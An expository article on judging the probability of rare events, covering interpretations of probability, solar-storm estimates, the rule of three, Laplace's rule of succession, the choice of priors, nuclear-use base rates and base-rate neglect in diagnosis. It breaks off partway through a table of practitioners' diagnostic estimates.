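# Judging the probability of rare events: base rates, trends and calibration

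## Two meanings of probability and what makes an event rare

Judging the probability of a rare event means estimating how likely something is when it has happened seldom or never, such as a great earthquake under a particular city, a new pandemic, or the collapse of a national power grid. People who insure against such events or build defences against them can start from how often similar events have happened, where a trend is heading, or a model of what causes the event. These methods often produce very different estimates. Philosophers dispute what the probability means, statisticians dispute how to estimate it from little data, and psychologists study how well people estimate it unaided.

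Competent people can reach very different probabilities for the same rare event, as estimates for solar storms show. In September 1859 an eruption on the Sun caused the Carrington event, one of the strongest disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field on record, and some telegraph stations stopped working for hours. A weaker storm in March 1989 brought down the Hydro-Québec grid and left six million people without power. Riley (2012), in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events*, put the chance of another storm of Carrington size in the next ten years at about 12%. Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, put it at 0.92%, with a 95% range from 0.46% to 1.87%. The first estimate is about thirteen times the second, although both use the same threshold, a depression of 850 nanotesla on the Dst index, which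 measures how far a storm depresses the magnetic field near the equator.

"Probability" has two common meanings, and the difference between them matters more for rare events than for most others. But the two sides' use of different meanings explains little of the gap between them.

### Frequency and degree of belief

For a frequentist, the probability of an event is the share of cases in which it occurs over a long run of comparable trials. The mathematician Richard von Mises defended a strict version of this view in his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. He defined probability within a *kollektiv*, an endless sequence of comparable observations. For example, each man in a large group of healthy forty-year-olds could be recorded as a one if he reaches his forty-first birthday and a zero if he dies before it. As the sequence grows, the share of ones approaches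 a fixed value, which is the probability of survival within that kollektiv. Von Mises also required the sequence to be random, meaning that selecting terms by a rule based on earlier terms does not change this value. This matches gamblers' experience that betting systems do not work. He granted that real sequences are finite, but argued that infinite ones are a useful idealization, like the infinite lines of geometry.

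On von Mises's definition, a probability is the share of cases in a long sequence, or kollektiv, in which an event occurs. A single man therefore has no probability of surviving the year, since he either survives or doesn't. He also belongs to many kollektivs with different shares, so several numbers could equally well be given as his probability. For the same reason, von Mises declined to say how probable it is that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth. The definition also gives no probability for a Carrington storm in the next ten years, unless one treats the coming decade as a member of a long sequence of similar decades.

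In a review of von Mises's work, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) accepted that the definition makes the question about one man meaningless, but thought the argument from many classes "really relevant to a different point". That seems right, because a man who belongs to several classes with different death rates still has a probability relative to each. Someone then has to choose among them, which is the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) adds a harsher objection, that von Mises's definition gives even a group of a million people no probability of death, because no real group is infinite. Frequentists can count actual outcomes instead, but then a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is.

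Bayesians avoid the difficulty by taking probability to be a degree of belief, which a person can hold about one man, one decade or Napoleon. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the modern view, defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Some sets of prices guarantee a loss. Suppose you would buy or sell for 10 cents a bet that pays $1 if the next Carrington storm comes in the 2030s, for 10 cents the same bet on the 2040s, and for only 15 cents a bet that pays $1 if it comes in either decade. An opponent can sell you the first two bets for 20 cents, buy the third from you for 15, and keep 5 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the only way to avoid one is to hold beliefs that obey the ordinary rules of probability.

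The degree-of-belief view allows a single event to have a probability, which von Mises denied. But it requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent, and a consistent person can believe almost anything. Frank Ramsey, who developed the view in the 1920s, saw that something more was needed. He argued that the best degree of belief to have that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. He thus used frequency as the standard for judging a belief, though not as the meaning of probability.

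### Bayes' theorem in odds form

A Bayesian also needs a rule for changing beliefs as evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem supplies it, and it is simplest in odds. The prior is the probability held before taking a piece of evidence into account, the posterior the probability held after, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Then:

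posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a test that is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A positive result is three times as probable for a sick patient as for a healthy one, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

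Frequentists accept this calculation because the prior odds are themselves a frequency, which someone could find by counting patients. They disagree with Bayesians when the prior is not a frequency in any sequence of cases, as when the two hypotheses are rival theories of how often the Sun produces great storms.

### Rates and the passage of time

Estimates of rare events come per year, per decade or per century, and comparing them takes a rule for moving between periods. Let p be the chance of the event in any one year, and suppose that years are independent, so that what happens in one leaves the chance in the others unchanged. The chance of getting through T years without the event is (1 − p)^T, and the chance of at least one occurrence is

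1 − (1 − p)^T

With p at 1% and T at 100 years, this gives 1 − 0.366, or 63.4%. A century has one event on average, but the events are not evenly spaced, so about 37% of centuries have none and about 26% have two or more.

The Poisson process is the same idea in continuous time. Events arrive at a constant average rate λ, and the chance of one arriving tomorrow does not depend on how long ago the last one came. The gaps between events follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of at least one event in time T is 1 − e^(−λT). Most estimates for solar storms assume a Poisson process. Such a process is stationary, meaning that its rate and its distribution of sizes stay the same over time.

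Moriña and colleagues tested the Poisson assumption on storms between 1957 and 2017 and found that it fails. Among storms stronger than 250 nanotesla, short and long gaps between storms were both more common than an exponential distribution predicts. The variance of the yearly count was 2.1 times its mean, whereas in a Poisson process the two are equal. These results show that storms cluster. Clustering concentrates the same number of storms in fewer years, which leaves more decades without any, so the compounding formula overstates the chance of at least one storm.

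### What a 95% bound means

Analysts usually report a rate with a bound around it, and the two schools mean different things by the bound. A 95% *confidence* bound comes from a method that, if used on many independent sets of data, would produce bounds containing the true rate 95% of the time. The statistician does not assign a probability to the true rate lying within the one bound reported, since it either does or does not. A 95% *credible* bound means that, given the prior, the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the rate lies within the bound.

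The two meanings of probability can give very different results when counts are low. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) works through the case of a detector that should register nine stray background events a year but by chance registers five. The standard 90% confidence method puts the upper bound on the real signal at 0.27 events a year. A Bayesian who starts by treating all signal strengths as equally plausible gets 3.88, about fourteen times as high. If the detector registers nine events in a second year, the Bayesian bound falls to 2.95 a year, while the confidence bound rises to 1.06. Users of the confidence method claim only that 90% of such bounds would be at or above the true signal if the experiment were run many times. They claim nothing about the bound from any one run, so the rise seems absurd only to someone who reads the bound as a judgment about the signal.

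For simple counts of rare events, the frequentist and Bayesian approaches mostly agree. The two formulas in that example become identical when there is no background to subtract. Love (2012), in *Credible occurrence probabilities for extreme geophysical events*, compared the two approaches for earthquakes, eruptions and magnetic storms, using Harold Jeffreys's standard prior for the Bayesian estimates. Both give a best estimate of k/τ, where k is the number of events and τ is the years of record, and nearly the same interval at about 95%, from (√k − 1)²/τ to (√k + 1)²/τ. For a single storm in the 153 years after 1859, the interval runs from zero to 2.6 storms per century. The ten-year probability is 6.3%, with a range of zero to 23%.

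Methods for calculating 95% confidence intervals can also produce intervals that contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In Open Philanthropy's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, David Roodman generated millions of artificial storm records for which the right answer was known. He used them to test various methods of calculating 95% intervals for the size of a once-a-century storm. With most methods, the intervals contained the true value only 85% to 90% of the time, because many standard methods assume large samples and extreme events are few. Using the method that was reliable in these tests widened Roodman's range for the probability of a Carrington storm from 0–4% per decade to 0–11.6%.

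### Three kinds of rare event

How much any of this matters depends on how much there is to count.

Some rare events have a record that analysts can use to estimate their probability. Geomagnetic storms stronger than 100 nanotesla have occurred about 65 times a decade since 1957, and the storm of May 2024, the strongest in two decades, falls within the range where analysts can fit a curve with some confidence. How rare that storm was still depends on what is measured. *The Probability of the May 2024 Solar Superstorm* gives a return period of 12.5 years for its magnitude and 41 years for its duration.

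Other events have only a handful of cases, and the count itself becomes uncertain. Love, in *Uncertainties in estimates of the occurrence rate of rare space weather events*, counted three geomagnetic storms since 1859 of at least 589 nanotesla, the level of March 1989, and estimated a probability of 17.8% per decade. Historians of the Sun have since gone back to old observatory logs and reports of auroras. Hayakawa, Cliver and colleagues (2025), in *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February*, put the storm of that month at 834 nanotesla or more, and cite reconstructions of about 907 for 1921 and 595 for 1909. With 1859 and 1989, that makes five. Over the same 153 years, five storms imply about 28% per decade, an increase that comes entirely from the revised historical record.

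The third kind of rare event has no precedent. No one has recorded a solar storm ten or a hundred times as strong as Carrington's. There are rules for estimating probabilities from zero occurrences, but analysts often borrow cases from elsewhere. The review *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites astronomers who found that stars like the Sun produce flares of the larger size about once in 800 years, and others who think the Sun, being quieter, does so a tenth as often. Analysts can also reason from physics, but our understanding of the physics can change too. *Are we underestimating the threat of solar storms?* (Mathewson, 2026) describes a study of an apparent limit on the Earth's response to solar wind. Using more than a million measurements from spacecraft close to the Earth, the researchers found no such limit, and traced its earlier appearance to instruments stationed too far upstream.

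### How little the label explains

Neither side in the dispute over the 12% and 0.92% figures argued from a personal degree of belief. Riley's method is to count storms and extrapolate. Yet Riley (2014) gave the likelihood of another Carrington event "in my lifetime" as the motivation for a later talk, *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events*, and that is a question about a single case. Conversely, *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* reports that one team forecast storms of the 1989 class with a Bayesian average built from the estimates that Riley, Roodman and Love's group had drawn from counted storms.

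The estimates differ because they use different curves. The Dst record since 1957 contains nothing stronger than 589 nanotesla, so anyone who uses it to estimate the chance of an 850-nanotesla storm has to extend a curve beyond the strongest storm on record. Riley assumed a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which a few very large events make up much of the total. Moriña's group found that an exponential tail, which thins out much faster, fits better, and they allowed for clustering. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, tried two curves and got 10.3% from one and 3.0% from the other, a lognormal. They warned that the result depends "crucially" on the definition of an extreme event, the model, the fitting technique and the data. Even the same type of curve can give different estimates. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2015), in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm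 intensity statistics*, also used a lognormal but estimated 1.13 storms a century, which is about a 10.7% chance per decade.

| Analysis | Treatment of the largest storms | Chance in ten years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | power law | about 12% | none |
| Love and colleagues | lognormal | 10.7% | 4.1–21.4% |
| Riley and Love | power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% |
| Love | no curve; one storm since 1859 | 6.3% | under 0.1–23% |
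| Riley and Love | lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% |
| Moriña and colleagues | exponential tail, clustered storms | 0.92% | 0.46–1.87% |
| Open Philanthropy | extreme value theory | 0.70% | 0–11.6% |

All but one of the ranges in the table extend above 8%, so most of these analysts disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. The exception is Moriña's group, whose narrow range doesn't account for the possibility that their model is wrong.

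Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from choosing which features of a situation to keep and then applying a model to them. Even the odds at roulette depend on ignoring the motion of the ball. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used this motion to predict the outcome better than the odds did, and they used it in casinos. The choices are not arbitrary, though, because the resulting predictions can be wrong. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, discusses what he calls Jeffreys's law, the principle that two forecasters who both succeed when tested must end up giving similar forecasts. Forecasters who give 12% and 0.92% for the same events therefore cannot both keep passing the tests.

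Testing probabilities of rare events against outcomes is slow, as the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose the two figures start at even odds and each is treated as fixed. A decade without a Carrington storm has a probability of 0.88 on Riley's figure and 0.99 on that of Moriña's group. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so such a decade lowers the probability that Riley's figure is right from 50% to 47%. A century without a storm would lower it only to about 23%. A single storm in the first decade would raise it to 93%.

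## Estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened

Often an event has not occurred in the available record, so its observed frequency is zero. A new drug may have caused no serious reaction in its trials, for example, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war for eighty years. Almost nobody takes zero as the estimate, just as a proofreader who has read twenty clean pages does not conclude that the book has no typos. But a clean record is still evidence, because a high risk becomes less plausible the longer the record lasts. Statisticians have two old rules that use the length of the record. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk, and the rule of succession gives an estimate of it.

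### The rule of three

Suppose that the event has the same chance p in every trial and that the trials are independent. Then the chance of n trials in a row without an occurrence is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To find an upper 95% confidence bound, a frequentist asks how large p could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty fluke, and so solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

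p ≈ 3/n

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in n pages and can be about 95% confident that the chance of a typo on any one page is below 3/n. That limit is 15% after twenty clean pages and 1.5% after 200. The approximation is slightly high for short records (the exact limit after twenty pages is 13.9%) and very good for long ones. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence, and for 99% the proofreader would use 4.6/n. The rule also assumes that every page is equally likely to contain a typo. If the author revised the opening chapters most carefully, twenty clean pages at the start are weak evidence about the end.

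According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise companies to apply the rule of three even to side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. Suppose a reaction affects one patient in 100,000 and did not appear in a trial of 300 patients. The rule then gives it a frequency of up to 1%, a thousand times the true figure. The 1% is correct as an upper bound, but anyone who reads it as an estimate will be badly wrong.

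After n trials without an event, the rule of three puts an upper limit of three on the average number of events in the next n trials. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, correct another misreading, that three also limits the actual number, which can exceed the average. They calculate that three limits the actual number with only 87.5% to 93.75% confidence, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

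### The rule of succession

A Bayesian needs a prior for p. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

If p has a particular value, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n, so Bayes' theorem gives each value of p a posterior weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. Over the whole range from 0 to 1 these weights add up to 1/(n + 1). Dividing by that total gives the posterior density, (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the event occurs in the next trial is the average of p under this density:

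∫ p (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that it occurs on the next trial. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the data, so the estimate never reaches zero. After twenty pages without a typo, the estimated chance of one on the next page is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

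Laplace's prior also gives an upper bound. The posterior probability that p exceeds some value x is (1 − x)^(n + 1), so the 95% credible bound solves (1 − x)^(n + 1) = 0.05. This is the frequentist equation with n + 1 in place of n, so the bound is about 3/(n + 1). After 167 trials without the event, the rule of three gives 1.80% and the Bayesian approximation gives 1.79%.

Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, identified the prior that makes the match exact. Its density is 1/(1 − p), so it favours high values of p slightly more than the uniform prior does. The difference hardly matters, because a record with no occurrences rules out high values anyway. Tasche studied loans to borrowers who almost never default. British rules required banks to estimate the default rate for such loans from an upper confidence bound, but left open which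 confidence level to use. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the bound is 0.47% at 95% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.17% at 50%. The posterior mean under a uniform prior, 2/1,002 or about 0.20%, doesn't require a confidence level. But it depends on the prior, and when the record contains no occurrences, the choice of prior can matter more than the data.

### How much the prior decides

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example of estimating a risk when no events have been observed. Radiologists inject contrast agents to make tissues visible on scans. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent. The maximum likelihood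 estimate, the value of p that makes the data most probable, is zero.

Winkler and colleagues describe priors with the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After r occurrences in n trials, the analyst updates the prior by adding r to a and n − r to b. The mean of any beta distribution is a/(a + b), so a beta prior works as if the analyst had already seen a occurrences in a + b trials. The uniform prior sets a and b to 1. Harold Jeffreys proposed setting both to ½, which puts more weight near 0 and near 1. He chose this prior so that the answer would be the same whether one describes the risk as a probability, as odds or on any other scale.

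Statisticians call such priors noninformative, meaning that they are supposed to let the data determine the estimate. For the new contrast agent, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 0.59% and a 95% bound of 1.8%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.30% and about 1.1%. The mean and the bound approach zero as a and b shrink together towards zero, and a third common prior, with both equal to zero, leaves all the probability at zero. With only ten patients, the bound could be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. These priors are also symmetric, so each puts half its probability on the new agent harming more than half of all patients, which no radiologist would believe.

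The alternative is an informative prior, which is based on what people know before the data come in. Winkler and colleagues set the prior mean at 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, five times as high. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits both judgments. After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% bound is 0.11%. The rule of three's figure is about eighty times that posterior mean.

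The bound is more trustworthy than the mean. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction, so the clean record is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer. Yet it cuts the estimate sevenfold, from 0.15% to 0.022%, because of the shape of the prior. Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, show that a beta distribution with a tiny mean and little weight behind it puts nearly all of its probability next to zero, with the mean far out in the upper tail. The contrast-agent prior gives slightly better than even odds that the risk is below one in 500 million, which few people who agreed to the mean and the 95% limit would knowingly accept.

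A prior with the same mean but more weight, equivalent to one reaction in 667 patients, gives a posterior mean of 0.12% and a bound of 0.36%. This is consistent with Winkler and colleagues' results. When they kept the mean fixed and varied the weight from 1 patient to 5,000, the bound changed a good deal but never rose above 0.4%. Knowing the old agent's risk therefore justifies a bound far below 1.8%, but the best estimate still varies about fivefold with the shape of the prior.

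### When a cautious estimate misleads

Winkler and colleagues took up the problem after James Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental programme that screened blood for genetic metabolic disorders. She was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 had correctly tested negative. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. The chance that Casey had it depended on the false-positive rate, and no one had yet seen a false positive.

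In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the prior odds are about 1 to 250,000, and the likelihood ratio is 0.999 divided by the false-positive rate. If that rate is zero, its maximum likelihood estimate, a positive result proves that Casey has the disorder. If it is 3/13,000, the upper bound from the rule of three, a positive result is about 4,330 times as probable for a sick baby as for a healthy one. Winkler and colleagues report the resulting chance of disease as 1.8%, though their inputs imply about 1.7%. To estimate the false-positive rate, they consulted medical experts and chose a prior equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding the 13,000 tests, which had no false positives, gives a posterior mean of 1/14,000 and a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder.

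The same clean record thus gives 100%, 1.8% or 5.3%. An analyst who uses the 95% bound to be cautious overstates the false-positive rate, and so understates the danger to the child. The posterior mean is the right input here because it is the chance that a healthy baby tests positive, averaged over all the possible false-positive rates. The result still depends on the prior, so a uniform prior would put Casey's risk at 4.9%, and the Jeffreys prior at 9.4%.

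### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Casey's doctors had 13,000 tests and a known prevalence, but for many of the risks that worry people most, the record is a single run of years. Hiroshima marked the eighty-first anniversary of its bombing in August 2026 (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*), and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki was bombed three days after Hiroshima. *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) describes an American nuclear strike on the buried site at Pickaxe Mountain as very unlikely, and notes that it would be the first use since 1945.

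If each year since then is one trial, n is 81 and s is 0. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7%, on the yearly chance. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/83, or 1.2%, and the Jeffreys prior gives ½ / 82 = 1/164, or 0.61%.

The next hundred years need more care. The obvious method is to put 1/83 into the compounding formula, which gives 1 − (82/83)^100, or about 70%. The Laplace posterior in fact gives only 55%. The compounding formula assumes a known, fixed yearly chance, like that of a die. Under Laplace's rule the chance is uncertain, and every further quiet year is evidence that it is low. The estimate is 1/83 for the first year, 1/84 for the second if the first is quiet, and 1/182 for the hundredth if all the others are. The chance of a century without nuclear use is therefore

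82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182 = 82/182

since every other number cancels. That is 45%, which leaves 55% for at least one use. The same gap appears if one thinks of the many possible values of p at once. Raising an already high yearly chance adds little to a century's risk, which cannot pass 100%, while lowering it can make a quiet century likely. Averaging the century's risk over the possible rates therefore gives less than the century's risk at the average rate. For the Jeffreys prior the right figure is 33%, and compounding 1/164 would give 46%. Someone who mistook the upper bound of 3.7% for an estimate and compounded that would get 98%.

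Laplace's figure depends on a strange starting point, because the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2 before any trials. An analyst applying the rule in August 1945 would have estimated a 50% chance of nuclear use in the following year, and only a 1 in 82 chance that the next 81 years would pass without it.

### The choice of time unit

Using a year as the trial is also arbitrary, since the event could happen at any moment and the analyst could as well count in months or decades. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, Epoch, 2022) illustrates how this choice changes the estimate, using two imaginary seismologists whose region has had no earthquake in ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a chance of 2/3 that the next decade will also be quiet. Byron treats it as ten trials and gets 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, which is 11/21, or 52%. Dividing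 the decade into N trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 50% as N grows.

The seismologists disagree because they began with different priors. Before any data arrive, a uniform prior on the chance per decade gives a quiet decade a probability of 1 in 2, whereas a uniform prior on the chance per year gives it 1 in 11. The nuclear record is long enough that the choice between years and months barely changes the forecast for the next century, which is 54.9% using years and 55.2% using months. With only a few years of data, the choice can change the forecast a great deal.

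To remove the arbitrary unit, Sevilla and Erdil model events as a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ and look for a prior that stays the same when the unit changes. Only a density proportional to 1/λ does. With at least one event on record it works well. With none, the posterior still puts infinite weight next to a rate of zero, and the calculation returns the absurd result that the event will never happen. They repair this by taking the limit of Laplace's rule as the time slices shrink to nothing. If T years have passed without an event, the chance of no event in the next t years is

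1/(1 + t/T)

They reach the same formula by a very different route, which gives simpler patterns a higher prior probability. For nuclear use, with T at 81 and t at 100, the chance of at least one use is 55.2%, which matches the limit that monthly counting was approaching. Starting the observation period right after an occurrence makes no difference here. Sevilla and Erdil advise analysts who start the period at the first event to leave that event out of the count, since the record was certain to include it.

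Their formula solves the problem of choosing a time unit, but it still leans, as Laplace's rule does, toward expecting the event to happen. It amounts to adding one imaginary occurrence to the record, and the chance of no event falls to zero as t grows, which implies that the event will happen sooner or later. If the event has not happened over a period of any length, the formula gives a 50% chance that it will happen within the next period of the same length. A bridge that opened a year ago and has not collapsed would have a 50% chance of collapsing within the next year. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this weakness and warn against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

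The choice of prior matters less when more events are on record. In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using the last three such earthquakes, they got 62% from the unit-free prior and 76% from Laplace's rule with time counted in months. Using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, they got 56% from the unit-free prior and about 60% from Laplace's rule with time counted in years.

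When no events have occurred, it may be better to bring in outside information. The researcher Tom Davidson does this by basing the first-year chance on comparable cases, while keeping the one imaginary occurrence from Laplace's rule. If the first-year chance is 1/M, the estimate after n years without an event is 1/(n + M). Laplace's rule is the special case in which M is 2. The table applies this formula to nuclear use with two illustrative values of M.

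| Starting assumption | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next 100 years | Chance it gave to 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior (Laplace) | 1.2% | 55% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.61% | 33% | 6.3% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 50 | 0.76% | 43% | 38% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 200 | 0.36% | 26% | 71% |

The last column shows how well each prior would have predicted the record. The prior with a first-year chance of 1 in 50 made 81 quiet years about thirty times as probable as Laplace's did, so an analyst who started with equal confidence in both should now strongly prefer it. But an analyst who picks 1 in 50 today already knows about the 81 quiet years, and if that knowledge influenced the choice, the calculation counts the same record twice. To avoid this, the analyst has to base the prior on comparable cases from outside the record. All the rows also assume that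 the yearly chance has stayed the same since 1945, despite changes in the number of nuclear states and the size of their arsenals.

### Bounding many unseen outcomes at once

The discussion so far has covered a single event chosen in advance, but people often want to know how likely any of the things they haven't yet seen could be. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives an example from New Zealand. In 2006 doctors diagnosed 58 new cancers among Maori women under thirty, and only 37 of the 75 types that the health ministry tracked appeared. The other 38 types could still occur, and each, taken alone, has a rule-of-three upper bound of 3/58, or 5.2% of cases.

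However, a 95% bound can fail 5% of the time, and with dozens of bounds the chance that at least one fails is much larger. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% error among all k possible types, which replaces the 3 with ln(k/0.05). For 75 types, the bound rises to 12.6%. Doctors recognise far more than 75 types of cancer, and the bound keeps growing as the list gets longer. An analyst may not know how long the list should be.

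Painsky found a bound that does not depend on the number of types. Each case belongs to exactly one type, so the types' shares add up to 100% however many types there are, and only a few can be large enough for their absence from 58 cases to be surprising. For 58 cases, Painsky's formula gives 95% confidence that no unseen type has a share above about 8.9%. No fixed bound can be much smaller, because Painsky shows an example with equally common types where the bound is almost exactly as large as it needs to be.

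The chance that the next case is of some new type is the sum of the shares of all the unseen types. Laplace's method, extended to 75 types, adds one imaginary case of each. Each unseen type then has a chance of 1/133, and all 38 together have a chance of about 29%. Estimates of this kind do badly when there are more possible types than cases. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a better estimate while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. They divided the number of types seen exactly once by the number of cases. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all.

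*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case in which several categories can appear in the same unit, as when one tumour carries many mutations. The model also fits a list of possible disasters, if the unit is a year and the disasters occur independently. If none of 100 kinds of disaster has occurred in 81 years, the corrected rule of three gives an upper bound of ln(100/0.05)/81, or 9.4%, on the yearly chance of the most likely one, compared with 3.7% for a single disaster named beforehand.

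Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list of possible categories has no limit, no bound based only on the length of the record can work. The categories' chances no longer have to add up to 100%, so there could always be so many fairly common ones that the sample misses at least one. They instead derive a valid bound from the average number of categories that appear in each unit, which limits how many common ones can exist. They applied it to genetic mutations in four types of cancer and found that any mutation not yet seen occurs in fewer than 5% of patients, and about 1% in breast cancer. New mutations still kept appearing at an almost constant rate as the number of patients grew, because so many rare ones remained.

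## Base rates and why people misjudge them

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a stated class of cases or per unit of time, found by counting. For Casey Smith's disorder, it is one baby in 250,000. A prior is what a person believes, whether or not the belief comes from a count. A base rate is often the best source of a prior, but people also take priors from theory, memory or experts, as Winkler and colleagues did for the false-positive rate of Casey's test.

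People who see the same events every day can still misjudge how common they are. Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents’ preliminary diagnoses*, asked 68 doctors in specialist training how common 24 diseases were among patients on the general medicine service of their Chicago hospital, and compared the answers with billing records. The doctors' average estimate for appendicitis was 0.57% of patients, compared with 0.10% in the records. For acute viral hepatitis it was 0.53%, compared with 3.9%. A typical doctor's estimates correlated with the records at about 0.6. Third-year doctors agreed with one another more than first-year doctors did, but their estimates were no closer to the records.

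### A positive test for a rare disease

The standard illustration is a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone picked at random tests positive. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 999. A positive result is 20 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one, so the likelihood ratio is 20. By Bayes' theorem the posterior odds are 20 to 999, a probability of 1.96%.

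Counting people gives the same answer with less work. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, about 50 test positive too. So about 51 people test positive, and one of them is sick.

A positive test result with a likelihood ratio of 20 is strong evidence. It makes a rare disease about twenty times as probable, but twenty times a very small probability is still small. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* attributes the usual mistake to confusing the strength of the evidence with the probability of the hypothesis. It gives the example of chest X-rays, which are positive for about 73% of people with tuberculosis, yet fewer than 0.3% of people with a positive X-ray have the disease.

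How likely a positive test is to be correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a calculation by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, for a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and gives a negative result to 98% of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, someone who tests positive has a 2.0% chance of being infected. If 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, the chance is 81.6%.

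In 1978 Casscells and colleagues put the one-in-a-thousand problem to a group of physicians. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that 18% of them gave the right answer of 2%, while 45% answered 95%. The question did not state how often the test detects the disease, so the physicians had to assume that it always does. Someone could reach 95% by subtracting the 5% false-positive rate from 100%, or by starting from even odds and correctly applying the likelihood ratio of 20. Both methods ignore the disease's prevalence of one in 1,000.

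Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found the same tendency in 1973. They asked people to judge whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer, after telling them that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Thompson and Schumann (1987) recount that people gave these proportions too little weight, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge by resemblance, so they think a man who sounds like an engineer probably is one, however few engineers there are in the group.

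### What doctors believe before and after a test

A textbook problem gives the base rate, but a doctor seeing a patient has to know it. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) studied both situations in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them physicians and about half still in training. For each of four ordinary cases, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published research. The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, with the range supported by the research in brackets.

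| Case and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
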